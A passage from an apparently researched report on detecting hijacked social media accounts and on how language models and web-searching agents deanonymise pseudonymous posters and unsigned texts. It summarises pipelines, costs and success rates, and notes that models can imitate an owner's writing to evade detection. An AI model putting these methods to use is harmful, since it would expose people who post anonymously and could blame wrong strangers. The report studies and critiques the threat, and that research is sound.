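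Farazmanesh, Foroutan and Jalaly Bidgoly (2022) framed the task as verification in *Compromised account detection using authorship verification*. One LSTM processes the new post, a second processes the account's previous post, and a classifier predicts whether the same person wrote both. The network needs no profile, so it could protect people who rarely post. Its accuracy was 89% with GloVe word vectors and 87% with another kind.

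The data included more than 86,000 tweets but came from only 20 accounts, ten of them hacked. Ten takeovers are too few to show how well the network would detect other intruders. Farazmanesh and colleagues used 80% of this data for training, so the network was probably tested on the same owners it had been trained on. The design also has a weakness, because if an intruder's first post gets through, the network compares the second with the first and accepts it as the same author's.

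The next table applies the false-positive rates of four detectors to a million genuine cases. The rates for Seyler and colleagues and for Phan are calculated from their published scores.

| Detector | What it judges | Genuine cases flagged | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPA without grouping | One tweet | 4% | 40,000 |
| Nauta and colleagues | One tweet | 0.5% | 5,200 |
| Seyler and colleagues, 2018 | A whole account | 7.6% | 76,000 |
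| Phan, five users | One tweet | 16% | 159,000 |

Farazmanesh and colleagues do not report false alarms and missed intruders separately. If their 11% error rate applied to each, a million genuine posts would produce 110,000 false alarms. None of these detectors is accurate enough to lock accounts automatically on a large platform, but one could use them to choose whom to ask for a second proof of identity, since a mistake would only delay the owner by a few seconds.

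### When the owner changes

A profile has to follow changes in the owner's habits, and COMPA does this by counting. The first eleven posts from kettle_and_tern came from two apps, six from the phone and five from the web. If the owner then used only a new phone app, the first post from it would score 1 for the app and the second 0.92. The score would reach 0 once the profile held six posts from the new app, because six is above the average for the three apps, which would then be 17/3, or about 5.7.

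A profile built from a long history adapts more slowly to new behaviour. Egele and colleagues built their Twitter profiles from a user's latest 400 tweets, or from the last three days of tweets if there were more of them. A person with two apps in a 400-tweet profile would need to post 134 tweets from a third app before COMPA treated it as normal. A shorter profile would adapt faster but lose seasonal habits.

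Nauta and colleagues proposed that when a tweet looks suspicious, the platform should ask the account's owner whether they sent it, and that every tweet the owner confirms or the program accepts should be added to the profile. Confirmation is safer, provided that the question goes to an email address or phone that the intruder doesn't control. If the program accepts posts automatically, a patient intruder can gradually change the profile by starting with posts that look harmless and moving towards the scam.

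New accounts have no established habits to compare new messages with. Egele and colleagues defended COMPA's ten-message minimum partly by arguing that accounts below it are too new or inactive to contribute much to a large campaign. That is reasonable for a platform trying to stop spam, but the minimum leaves newcomers unprotected if a former partner breaks into their account. In VanDam's tests, CAUTE and the methods it was compared with all improved when they had more of a user's tweets.

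### Intruders who write like the owner

Besides automated spam, Nauta and colleagues found tweets that an acquaintance had sent to humiliate the account's owner. Someone who picks up the owner's unlocked phone posts from the usual app, in the usual language and perhaps at a usual hour, so only the wording can reveal the intrusion, and a friend may know the owner's wording well enough to copy it.

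Egele and colleagues thought imitation would take criminals too much effort, because they would have to collect each victim's history while platforms tried to stop automated copying. Large language models have weakened that argument. Some can recognise prolific authors from a single post, and the same knowledge lets them write like those authors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, 2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and the subreddit. They then showed the model each comment and asked who had written it.

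| Accounts | Number | Model named the target from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Identified, but not familiar | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

Over all 565 accounts, the model named the target 88 times, or 16%. The 45% applies only to people whose writing it already knew and could recognise. The model was also judging its own work, and may have responded to features that would not convince a friend of the user or fool a detector trained on the user's posts. However, it was given no examples of the users' writing. An intruder can give a model the entire posting history, which would probably improve the imitations, especially for users the model doesn't know.

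A platform could look for signs of machine writing instead. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged 0.01% of English texts written by people. Those documents averaged 751 words, however, while post 12 has eleven. Many genuine owners also use AI to write their posts, so detecting AI writing would not show that an intruder had taken over the account.

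Language models also threaten COMPA's grouping, since they can reword an advertisement for each hijacked account until no two versions share four consecutive words. Egele and colleagues suggested grouping messages by the page that a link finally opens, which is harder to vary than the wording because the criminals still need to send victims to a page.

### Logins, devices and connected apps

Egele and colleagues note that a social network running COMPA itself could add signals not visible in posts, such as the internet address and browser used to send each message. Someone who copies the owner's style perfectly may still log in from a new device in another country. Companies were already using such signals when Nauta and colleagues wrote. Google, for example, emailed users the time and place of a suspicious login. Other researchers have profiled how people click around Facebook, which can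 show that a stranger is reading an account before they post anything.

These signals can also help predict takeovers. *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* (2019), published by Yahoo's research group, describes a system that uses account activity records to predict which accounts intruders will compromise. Its designers tested it on four months of data from a working service with hundreds of millions of users, a scale that no outside study of tweets could match. A platform could ask the people at highest risk to change their passwords before a takeover happened. Network researchers have also trained neural networks on access logs, partly to predict which new behaviour is normal for a user, so that a new routine sets off fewer false alarms.

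Login records produce false alarms too, because a login by a user on holiday abroad looks much like one by a foreign attacker. They also miss takeovers that involve no login. Users often give other companies' apps permission to post for them, and Egele and colleagues found that criminals frequently sent malicious messages through such apps. Phan describes how attackers broke into Twitter Counter, a service connected to many official Twitter accounts, and tweeted from those accounts without stealing any passwords. The owners' devices and locations would have looked normal. In a case like that, the app's name is the best clue, and the platform can stop all the posts at once by cutting off the app.

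## Matching pseudonymous accounts to other accounts and to names

In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of almost half a million subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, replacing each name with a number. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that this did very little to hide subscribers' identities. Some subscribers also rated films under public profiles on the website IMDb. The researchers' program took one person's IMDb ratings and searched the Netflix records for similar ratings of the same films on nearby dates. Matches on films that few people had rated counted for more than matches on popular ones. The program picked the best-matching record only if it scored much higher than the second-best, and otherwise gave no answer.

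Lermen and colleagues built their own version of this attack, which gives a film that c people have discussed a weight of 1/log(1 + c). With natural logarithms, a film that ten people have discussed gets 0.42 and one that 10,000 have discussed gets 0.11, so agreement about one obscure film counts almost as much as agreement about four popular ones.

A few ratings are enough to identify a subscriber. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, re-ran the attack on pools of 1,000 Netflix subscribers. They gave the attack program two to eight of a subscriber's ratings, after shifting about half the scores by one star and moving the dates by up to three weeks. They also gave the task to agents, which are language models that can run programs and work through a task in several steps.

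| Ratings known | Classical program | GPT-5 agent | Claude 4.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 79% | 53% |
| 4 | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| 6 | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| 8 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The method in the classical column allows dates to differ by up to 21 days, which matches the noise. Ko and colleagues' headline comparison, 79% against 56%, uses a version that allowed only 14 days. With four or more ratings, the agents were little or no more accurate than a method from 2008. But they saved labour, because they needed only general instructions to compare films, scores and dates, and nobody had to design a scoring formula.

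Ratings consist of titles, stars and dates that can be compared directly, but posts do not. After 2008, researchers found other structured traces that could identify people, such as their connections on a social network or the groups they had joined. To compare prose, they counted features of style. In 2012 Narayanan and several other researchers tried this on 100,000 blogs, and their program picked the right author for about one unsigned text in five. When the program could decline to answer, its precision rose above 80%, but it found only half as many authors. The neural user embeddings described earlier learn their own features, but they also only compare one body of writing with another. None of these methods could use the facts in the posts as an investigator does, by noticing that only a few towns fit mentions of a ferry, a hospital ward and a dunlin.

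### Known answers without unmasking anyone

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, measured how well large language models can use such facts to deanonymise accounts. Scoring an attack requires knowing the right answer, and for a truly pseudonymous account researchers can get it only by unmasking someone. The team avoided this in two ways.

Researchers made test cases with known matches in two ways. The first was to collect people who had openly linked their accounts, for example by putting a LinkedIn address in their biography on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A language model then removed the link, along with names, usernames, personal websites and code repositories. Institutions, places, interests and the names of colleagues stayed in, because looking those up does not lead straight to the person. The second way was to split one Reddit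 user's history in two and treat the parts as separate accounts. In both cases, the attack has to recover a link that the researchers removed.

### An agent with web access

In the simplest test, Lermen and colleagues had a language model summarise a person's posts, removed anything that directly identified the person, and had an agent search the web for a name. They withheld the agent, its prompts and its settings to prevent misuse.

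| People searched for | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |
| Scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 | 82% |

Each search cost $1 to $4, so each correct name on Hacker News cost $1.50 to $6. A skilled person could have followed the same clues, but it would have taken hours. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues later estimated an 18-fold saving for agents that compile dossiers on named people, in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026).

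The Reddit users who discussed careers were harder to find, probably because many of their comments were about software jobs in general and, without the direct identifiers, mentioned no employer or project that set them apart.

The scientists are the only people in the table who were anonymous to begin with. Anthropic had published partly redacted conversations with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Tianshi Li had already identified 6 of 24 scientists by matching their descriptions of projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. They had to check the answers by hand, so nobody is certain how many of the nine names are right.

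Ko and colleagues gave an agent a similar task with the search logs that AOL released in 2006, which identified users by number instead of name. They picked 40 histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, leaving out any in which people had searched for their own names. For 10 of these histories, the agent found an identity that the researchers could corroborate. In a separate test with invented records, Claude 4.5 linked a record to a named individual in 16 of 20 cases when the instructions asked only for an ordinary analysis, so an analyst could identify someone without intending to.

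### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

A web-searching agent is hard to study because it gives a single pair of precision and recall values instead of a curve, and because nobody can tell how much the search engine contributed. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack with a fixed pool of candidates and four stages, each of which they could switch off or replace.

In the Extract stage, a language model writes a short profile from an account's posts. For kettle_and_tern, it might describe a night-shift nurse who lives near a ferry, counts wading birds and bakes sourdough. Netflix's own database served the same purpose in 2008, but this stage works on any kind of text.

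The Search stage turns each profile into an embedding and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest. This resembles a search with user embeddings, but these embeddings represent the profile's meaning rather than the subject's writing style. Search takes little enough computation to run over the whole pool, but it often ranks the right person near the top rather than first.

In the Reason stage, a language model compares the person with the leading candidates and picks one or none. In two of the three tests, a stronger, more expensive model then checks the choice. It checks only one pair per search, which keeps the cost low. A profile of another nurse who lives by the sea and bakes might have an embedding very close to kettle_and_tern's, but a model that reads both profiles can tell them apart because the other nurse works days and is afraid of birds.

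The Calibrate stage gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the attacker discards matches below a threshold. Embedding similarity works poorly as this score. When the researchers ranked Reddit accounts by how similar each was to its best match, accounts with a true match in the pool were hardly more common at the top than at the bottom.

The first test was to find the accounts of 987 people among about 89,000 Hacker News users, starting from their named LinkedIn profiles, as a stalker would. The classical method represented each person by 332 attributes, such as programming languages, employers and cities.

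| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% | Recall at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and Search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| All stages, little reasoning | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| All stages, more reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The Reason stage doubled recall at 90% precision and raised it tenfold at 99%. Letting the checking model reason longer helped only at the strictest thresholds.

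The recall figures in the 99% precision column depend on very few errors. A recall of 45.1% is 445 people, and the attack named only about four wrong accounts in reaching it. A recall of 4.4% is 43 people, and a single error would have pushed precision below 98%, so Search on its own must have made none up to that point. A few errors higher up the list would change either figure greatly. In a separate analysis of pool size, the full attack on the same 89,000 candidates reached only 33.0% recall at 99% precision, and Lermen and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two analyses agree to within a point at 90% precision, so the recall figure at that level is more reliable.

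### Two halves of a Reddit account

For the second kind of test, Lermen and colleagues took 5,000 Reddit users who had been active for at least three years. They split each user's comments into an earlier and a later part, left out the year in between, and kept only users with at least 100 comments in each part. The attack had to match each earlier part to the same user's later part among 10,000 candidates, half of which came from users outside the 5,000. The classical method compared the subreddits people had commented in and gave more weight to smaller subreddits.

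| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% | Recall at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Extract and Search | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| With Reason | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| With Reason and Calibrate | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

The Search stage ranked the right person first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time. The Reason stage received only those 15 candidates, so no later stage could raise recall above about 80%.

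Calibration made the biggest difference at high precision. The attack calibrated its proposed matches by running a tournament among them. A language model judged which of two matches was more plausible, and a program turned the wins and losses into chess-style ratings. Each round paired matches with similar ratings. Fifteen rounds of about 2,500 comparisons required about 37,500 in total, whereas comparing every possible pair would have required roughly 12.5 million.

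A tournament needs many entrants, so it can help a government or data broker link accounts in bulk, but it can't help someone looking for a single person. It can also perform worse than confidence scores. On the film test described next, a tournament judged by a smaller model had a recall of 3.6% at 90% precision, compared with 8.7% for the confidence scores of the stronger checking model.

### How much people give away

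The film test was the most similar to the Netflix attack. It covered 9,781 people who in 2024 had posted both in Reddit's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as one about horror. Lermen and colleagues treated each person's posts in the main community as one account and their posts in the smaller ones as another. The profiles contained only opinions about films, not details such as jobs or home towns. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, while the classical method's recall was close to zero.

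| Films discussed in both places | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The average is low because most people had revealed little, and nearly half had only one film in common between their two accounts. Among those with ten or more, the attack found about half at 90% precision from their taste in films alone. The average also excludes anyone with no film in common, so it would be lower still across all users of these communities.

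### When most people have no match

In every result so far, the person the attack was looking for was in the pool, which a real investigator can't count on. Lermen and colleagues write precision as a function of π, the share of searches for which a match exists:

> Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of people with a match for whom the system names the wrong person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people with no match for whom the system names anyone.

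Suppose an attack has a TPR of 50% and an FMR and FPIR of 1% each, and someone runs it on 10,000 accounts. These rates are invented for the example.

| Share with a match | Right names | Wrong names, match existed | Wrong names, no match existed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 100 | 0 | 98% |
| 10% | 500 | 10 | 90 | 83% |
| 1% | 50 | 1 | 99 | 33% |

The attack is equally good in each row, and only the base rate changes.

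An attacker can respond by raising the threshold, but this lowers recall. To measure the loss, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match in the pool and calculated recall for different values of π, the share of searches with a match. They left out the tournament because it would have been too expensive to rerun. Recall at 90% precision was still about 9% even if only one search in 10,000 had a match.

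The 9% figure is less reliable than it looks. Because matches are so rare, a precision of 90% allows only about one false name per million searches without a match, and the researchers ran 5,000 such searches. A single false name among them would have reduced precision to about 4%, so the 9% must come from a threshold that produced none. But a true rate of one false name in 10,000 searches would also probably produce none in 5,000, and precision would then be about 8%. The test is too small to distinguish between these rates. Lermen and colleagues note that the estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

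*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes a related test that also included outsiders, people who were not among the known users. Some companies pass their customers' questions to chatbots without revealing who asked, and the researchers tried to match such conversations to known users by comparing embeddings. They re-identified 50% to 75% of about 30 users in a collection of conversations about software, and at most 10% of 500 to 1,500 users in a general collection. The threshold also accepted up to 10% of the outsiders as matches, so in the general collection, with as many outsiders as known users, there could be as many wrong matches as right ones.

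### A million candidates

To measure the effect of pool size, Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with smaller pools and found that recall fell by a roughly constant amount each time the pool grew tenfold. For the full attack at 90% precision, the fitted line is:

> Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

N is the number of candidates. For a million, log₁₀(N) is 6, which gives 98.35 − 53.28, or about 45%.

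| Candidates | Extract and Search | Full attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million (projected) | 12.1% | 45.1% |
| 100 million (projected) | 0% | 27.4% |

The projected 45.1% happens to equal the recall measured at 99% precision with 89,000 candidates, but the projection is for 90% precision.

Recall on Reddit falls by roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase in candidates, nearly twice as fast as on LinkedIn profiles. A similar extrapolation from the Reddit results gives about 35% recall for a million candidates, although the attack did better on Reddit than on LinkedIn when both pools held 10,000. The rate of decline evidently depends on the data, and nobody has measured it for the case an investigator would care about, a cautious person with a second account on another site.

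The Reddit line is extrapolated from three pool sizes, the largest of them 10,000, to a pool of a million, which is a hundred times larger. Lermen and colleagues call it a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error. It also assumes that everyone has a match. In a real search through a million accounts, some people would have no match, and no experiment has tested that at such a scale. I read 35% to 45% as evidence that a large platform is no longer too big to search, not as a forecast of how many of its users an attacker could identify.

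### Objections

The gap between the new attack and the "classical" method is wider than it should be because Lermen and colleagues compared their attack only with versions of the Netflix method. They tested none of the neural author embeddings developed since 2019, such as Andrews and Bishop's network or LUAR, which would surely have beaten the 0.4% achieved with the list of subreddits. The comparison within the pipeline is fairer because every row after the first uses language models, and there the Reason and Calibrate stages clearly help.

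A more common objection is that the test users were not trying to hide their identities. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address in a public biography has little reason to be careful in other posts, which remain after the address is removed. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high as a result. They reply that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for real targets, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average person. They therefore argue that a name from a strict attack is likely to be right in any setting.

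The first half of that reply is plausible, but the second does not follow from it, because precision falls when there are fewer correct matches, even if the attacker makes no more mistakes. In the LinkedIn test, recall was 45.1% at 99% precision, so about 0.46% of searches returned a wrong name. If recall fell to 5% for cautious people and the rate of wrong names stayed the same, precision would be 92%. At 1% recall, it would be 69%.

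Splitting one account avoids the bias towards people who link their profiles, but two halves of an account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. A person who opens a second account to talk about an illness or an employer may avoid their usual subjects there. Lermen and colleagues respond that they removed a year of comments between the halves and that the attack worked in several quite different set-ups. The gap rules out matches based on the same news story or holiday, but not matches based on lasting habits such as the birdwatching, which the owner of kettle_and_tern would keep out of a second account if they wanted to stay hidden.

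### Tests by other researchers

Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data, so outsiders can't simply repeat the experiments. The closest independent check is *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026). Li had already identified six of the interviewed scientists. Wen and Li then tried to identify everyone in Anthropic's collection of 1,250 interviews with scientists, creative professionals and other workers. After several rounds of checking, they had 43 matches, or 3.4%.

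This 3.4% is far below Lermen and colleagues' 9 out of 33, mainly because those 33 were scientists who had described research that could be traced to a publication. Nine out of all 125 scientists would be 7%. Most people in the collection had ordinary jobs and less of a public record. The true share of identifiable people could be higher than 3.4%, since the search may have missed some, or lower, since a few of the 43 may be wrong.

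To test identification against known answers, Wen and Li chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions. A language model then used facts from the web to write a fictional interview with each person. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The best five of 15 set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases, and the slowest of the five took a little over four minutes on average. Because the subjects had all put themselves in public view, Wen and Li warn against treating these rates as estimates for the population as a whole.

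They also found that a separate Calibrate stage may be unnecessary. Across the six strongest set-ups, 18% to 45% of all the names the agents proposed were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those they labelled as high-confidence. The labels were less reliable for some other models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44% of the answers marked "high" were right, compared with 97% of those marked "very high".

When the right name appeared in the search results but the agent did not choose it, the agent named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Such errors leave the interviewee's privacy intact, but a stranger gets blamed for what the interviewee said.

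Newer models are much better at identifying people from text. On 143 interviews where at least one set-up had identified the speaker, GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, named the right person 42% of the time with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, did so 95% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. Lermen and colleagues used models from 2025, so the recall they reported is probably lower than the same four stages would achieve now.

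### Reasoning or remembering

The models may also have memorised the posts, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in the training data of most language models. A model that seems to deduce an identity may therefore be recalling it. Lermen and colleagues reply that more reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain, and that LinkedIn profiles are probably not in the training data. They add that the threat is the same either way for people whose posts are in the training data.

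The argument from reasoning is weaker than it seemed in February. Desai and colleagues found that when models without web access name an author from a single text, accuracy depends on how much of the author's writing was in the training data and how much reasoning the model does. More reasoning therefore helps a model recall its training data as well as deduce who the author is.

Wen and Li tested the question directly by switching off web search. Three models with downloadable weights still named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews. For two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, the researchers then divided the successes with web search by how the name had first come up. When the agent had searched for the name before any result contained it, about 80% of the answers were still right without the web. When the name had first appeared in a search result, only 25% of Kimi K3's answers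 and 18% of GLM-5.3 Flash's were. In about half of these two models' successes, the agent already had a name in mind and used the web to confirm it.

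## Naming the author of a single post from a model's memory

If an agent produces a name before it searches, the name must come from the model's training. A large language model can also use what it learned in training to name the author of an unsigned text, without a candidate pool, a search engine or a sample of anyone's writing. Most of the attacks described so far needed at least one of these.

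No lab publishes enough about its training data for outsiders to check how such a memory forms, but it probably forms as the model learns to predict the next word of an enormous amount of text. On a stored page of Reddit comments, each comment appears beside a username, so a model that has linked a username with waders and double dots will predict that account's next comment a little better. The result resembles the author classifier that Wu and colleagues trained, except that nobody chose which authors to include. It covers anyone who has written enough in the places where AI companies collect text.

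Writers began to report this ability in 2026. The *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* on the website Gwern.net lists several accounts, mostly about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*, the journalist Kelsey Piper tested chatbots on her own writing, some of it unpublished. Claude named her as the author of a school progress report, a fantasy novel and a college application essay that she had written 15 years earlier. Piper has published a great deal, so her results are weak evidence that chatbots can identify people who haven't.

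### Ruling out memorised answers

A model trained on a text that included its author's name can simply recall the name. Desai and colleagues avoided this by using 18,677 texts that were either private or new.

The private texts were peer reviews of research papers. The 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) was the source of 15,136 of them, and it never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study who had been a programme chair of the conference, ran this part alone with an ethics board's approval and sent the model providers only the text of each review. Six researchers contributed another 398 reviews of their own.

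The new texts were research papers, stories, published journal reviews and Reddit comments, all posted after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest model in the study, Claude Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November, about ten days after the collection ended. Its main training data stops in June, but later training stages can include newer text, so the ICML reviews are the safer test for this model.

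The researchers removed names and other direct clues such as links to personal pages, then asked each model to name the author, list the features that pointed to that person and state its confidence. They used the companies' APIs because, in an early run on text written by the account holder, Anthropic's coding tool had quoted that person's email address. The same leak could affect the results of people who test their own writing in an app.

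The table shows how often each model named the right person. For papers, any co-author counted.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Reviews from six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
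| Research papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The ICML figure for Fable 5.2 allows abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact spelling it is 50.2%, which is still high given that the data include 3,342 ICML reviewers. The models did worst on the journal reviews, partly because they named the reviewer in only 1% to 4% of the roughly half that an AI detector classed as machine-written. On the other half, Fable 5.2 was right 39% of the time, and 78% of the time on reviews for the Nature family of journals.

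### With a list, and with older models

For 2,000 of the ICML reviews, Desai and colleagues also gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public reviewer list. Accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so accuracy could not exceed 84%. The model picked the right name for about nine in ten of the reviews whose author was listed.

Older models needed such a list. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) describes a test of Qwen2.5-72B, a model released in September 2024 with downloadable weights. Given candidate authors for an anonymous scientific text, the model ranked the right one first about 40% of the time. When it kept every candidate above a confidence threshold, it kept about two names on average, and these included the true author in 61.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for human judges. These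 scores are not directly comparable with those for ICML, since the texts and candidates differ.

Desai and colleagues tested only models from 2026 at naming people, so their study can't show how a 2025 model would have done without a list. They cite two 2025 studies in which models identified famous authors but struggled with less popular ones. Models improved quickly within 2026, with Fable 5.2 naming nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Fable 5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting, but this probably explains little of the gap, because raising Opus 5.5 to the same setting hardly changed its score in a separate test on Reddit accounts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the table with downloadable weights, was right about one time in twenty on Reddit.

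### Why familiarity predicts success

The models did best on people who had written a lot in public. Desai and colleagues counted how many posts and comments each Reddit user had made in the same subreddit between June 2025 and May 2026.

| Posts and comments in the year | Test comments | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
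| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The 2% in the first row represents a single comment. Fiction shows the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author of every story by a writer with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of 4% of stories by writers with no Goodreads profile.

Desai and colleagues wanted to know how much of a person's writing a model had processed in training, and posting activity is only a proxy for that. AI companies keep their training data private, so the researchers gave a model only a name or username, had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3 twice, and averaged the ratings. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5's ratings separated the Reddit accounts it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for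 posting activity.

The rating presumably works because both tasks draw on the same memory. A model that has linked a username with a subject and a writing style can go from the name to the description, as in the rating, or from the description to the name. Models also recall obscure facts less often than well-known ones, probably for the same reason.

The ratings are imperfect. On Reddit, more than half of Gemini 4 Argon's right answers were for accounts it had rated below 1.5, although it identified only 6% of those accounts' comments. Some communities also seem better represented than others. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a subreddit about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming discussions to improve their models' coding.

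The method fails for most people. Fable 5.2 named only 26% of the 860 Reddit users even once, and the sample favours people who write long comments, since each comment had at least 200 words.

### More reasoning and longer texts

Extra reasoning helps mainly with people the model remembers at least slightly. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 at four reasoning settings on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, and grouped the accounts by the model's own ratings.

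| Familiarity rating | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 7% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 72% | 71% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 90% | 89% |

A model can name a very familiar author at once, so longer reasoning adds little. For a faintly familiar author, longer reasoning may help the model work from the subject to a community and then to a name. The row for slightly familiar accounts covers only 19, so its percentages are rough, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most in that group.

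Longer texts are easier to attribute because each additional sentence can contain another habit or fact that rules people out. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 over 4,000 words. Better-known writers may publish longer pieces, which could explain some of that difference. Among the six researchers' reviews, the model identified the author of 68% of ordinary reviews but 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write.

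The "single post" in these results is therefore long. The nine posts that the owner of kettle_and_tern wrote in their own words total 91 words, less than half the length of the shortest Reddit comment in the study. An account with so little text would also have had almost no effect on the model during training.

The Reddit test also used comments that people had posted under their usual usernames, with the names removed. Like the test on split Reddit accounts, it doesn't measure how often a model would recognise someone who writes more guardedly from a throwaway account.

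### What the models cite

The models' explanations usually covered both content and style. Fable 5.2 correctly named Joyce Carol Oates as the author of a new story in *The New Yorker* with 93% confidence, citing the theme, sentences without subjects, sentences that begin with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. It also correctly identified the author of a review for *Nature Sustainability*, with a stated confidence of 27%. There it relied on the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist reading of the link between income and happiness, and British spelling.

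A model's explanation may not match the calculation that produced the name, so experiments that remove information are better evidence. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 increasing amounts of 34 recent papers that an AI detector had classed as human-written. Given only five keywords and asked to name two researchers who work on the topic, it named a co-author for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when it had the full text and was asked who wrote it. For published reviews, it named the reviewer 28% of the time from the review itself, but only 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. Knowing who works on a topic therefore explains part of the success with papers but almost none of it with reviews.

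Some authors reveal their identity by citing their own work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who did this and 17% of those who did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation.

### Buterin's challenge

In July 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tested the claim that AI would end online anonymity. He announced that he had published a document about Ethereum without his name on it in the 2020s, and invited people to find it. He estimated that 200 to 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important as his.

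Someone using an AI system found the text. Buterin then explained that he had written it in Chinese in 2024, translated it into English with a Qwen2.5 model on his own computer, and corrected the translation by hand. By his account, the AI had detected his intellectual habits and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms, which remained the same when he disguised only the prose. Desai and colleagues likewise found that AI rewording gave the least protection to people who wrote stories and research papers.

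The challenge reversed the task in the Desai study. Participants knew that the author was Buterin, who has published a large body of signed work, and had to find his text in a field he had already narrowed to one subject and one decade. Any number of people could guess, and one right answer was enough. The result shows that a careful disguise can fail, but not how often. Buterin also had to confirm the answer, which a person who wanted to stay hidden would not do.

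### A named guess as evidence

A model's stated confidence is informative, though how informative depends on the model. The table covers only the new public texts.

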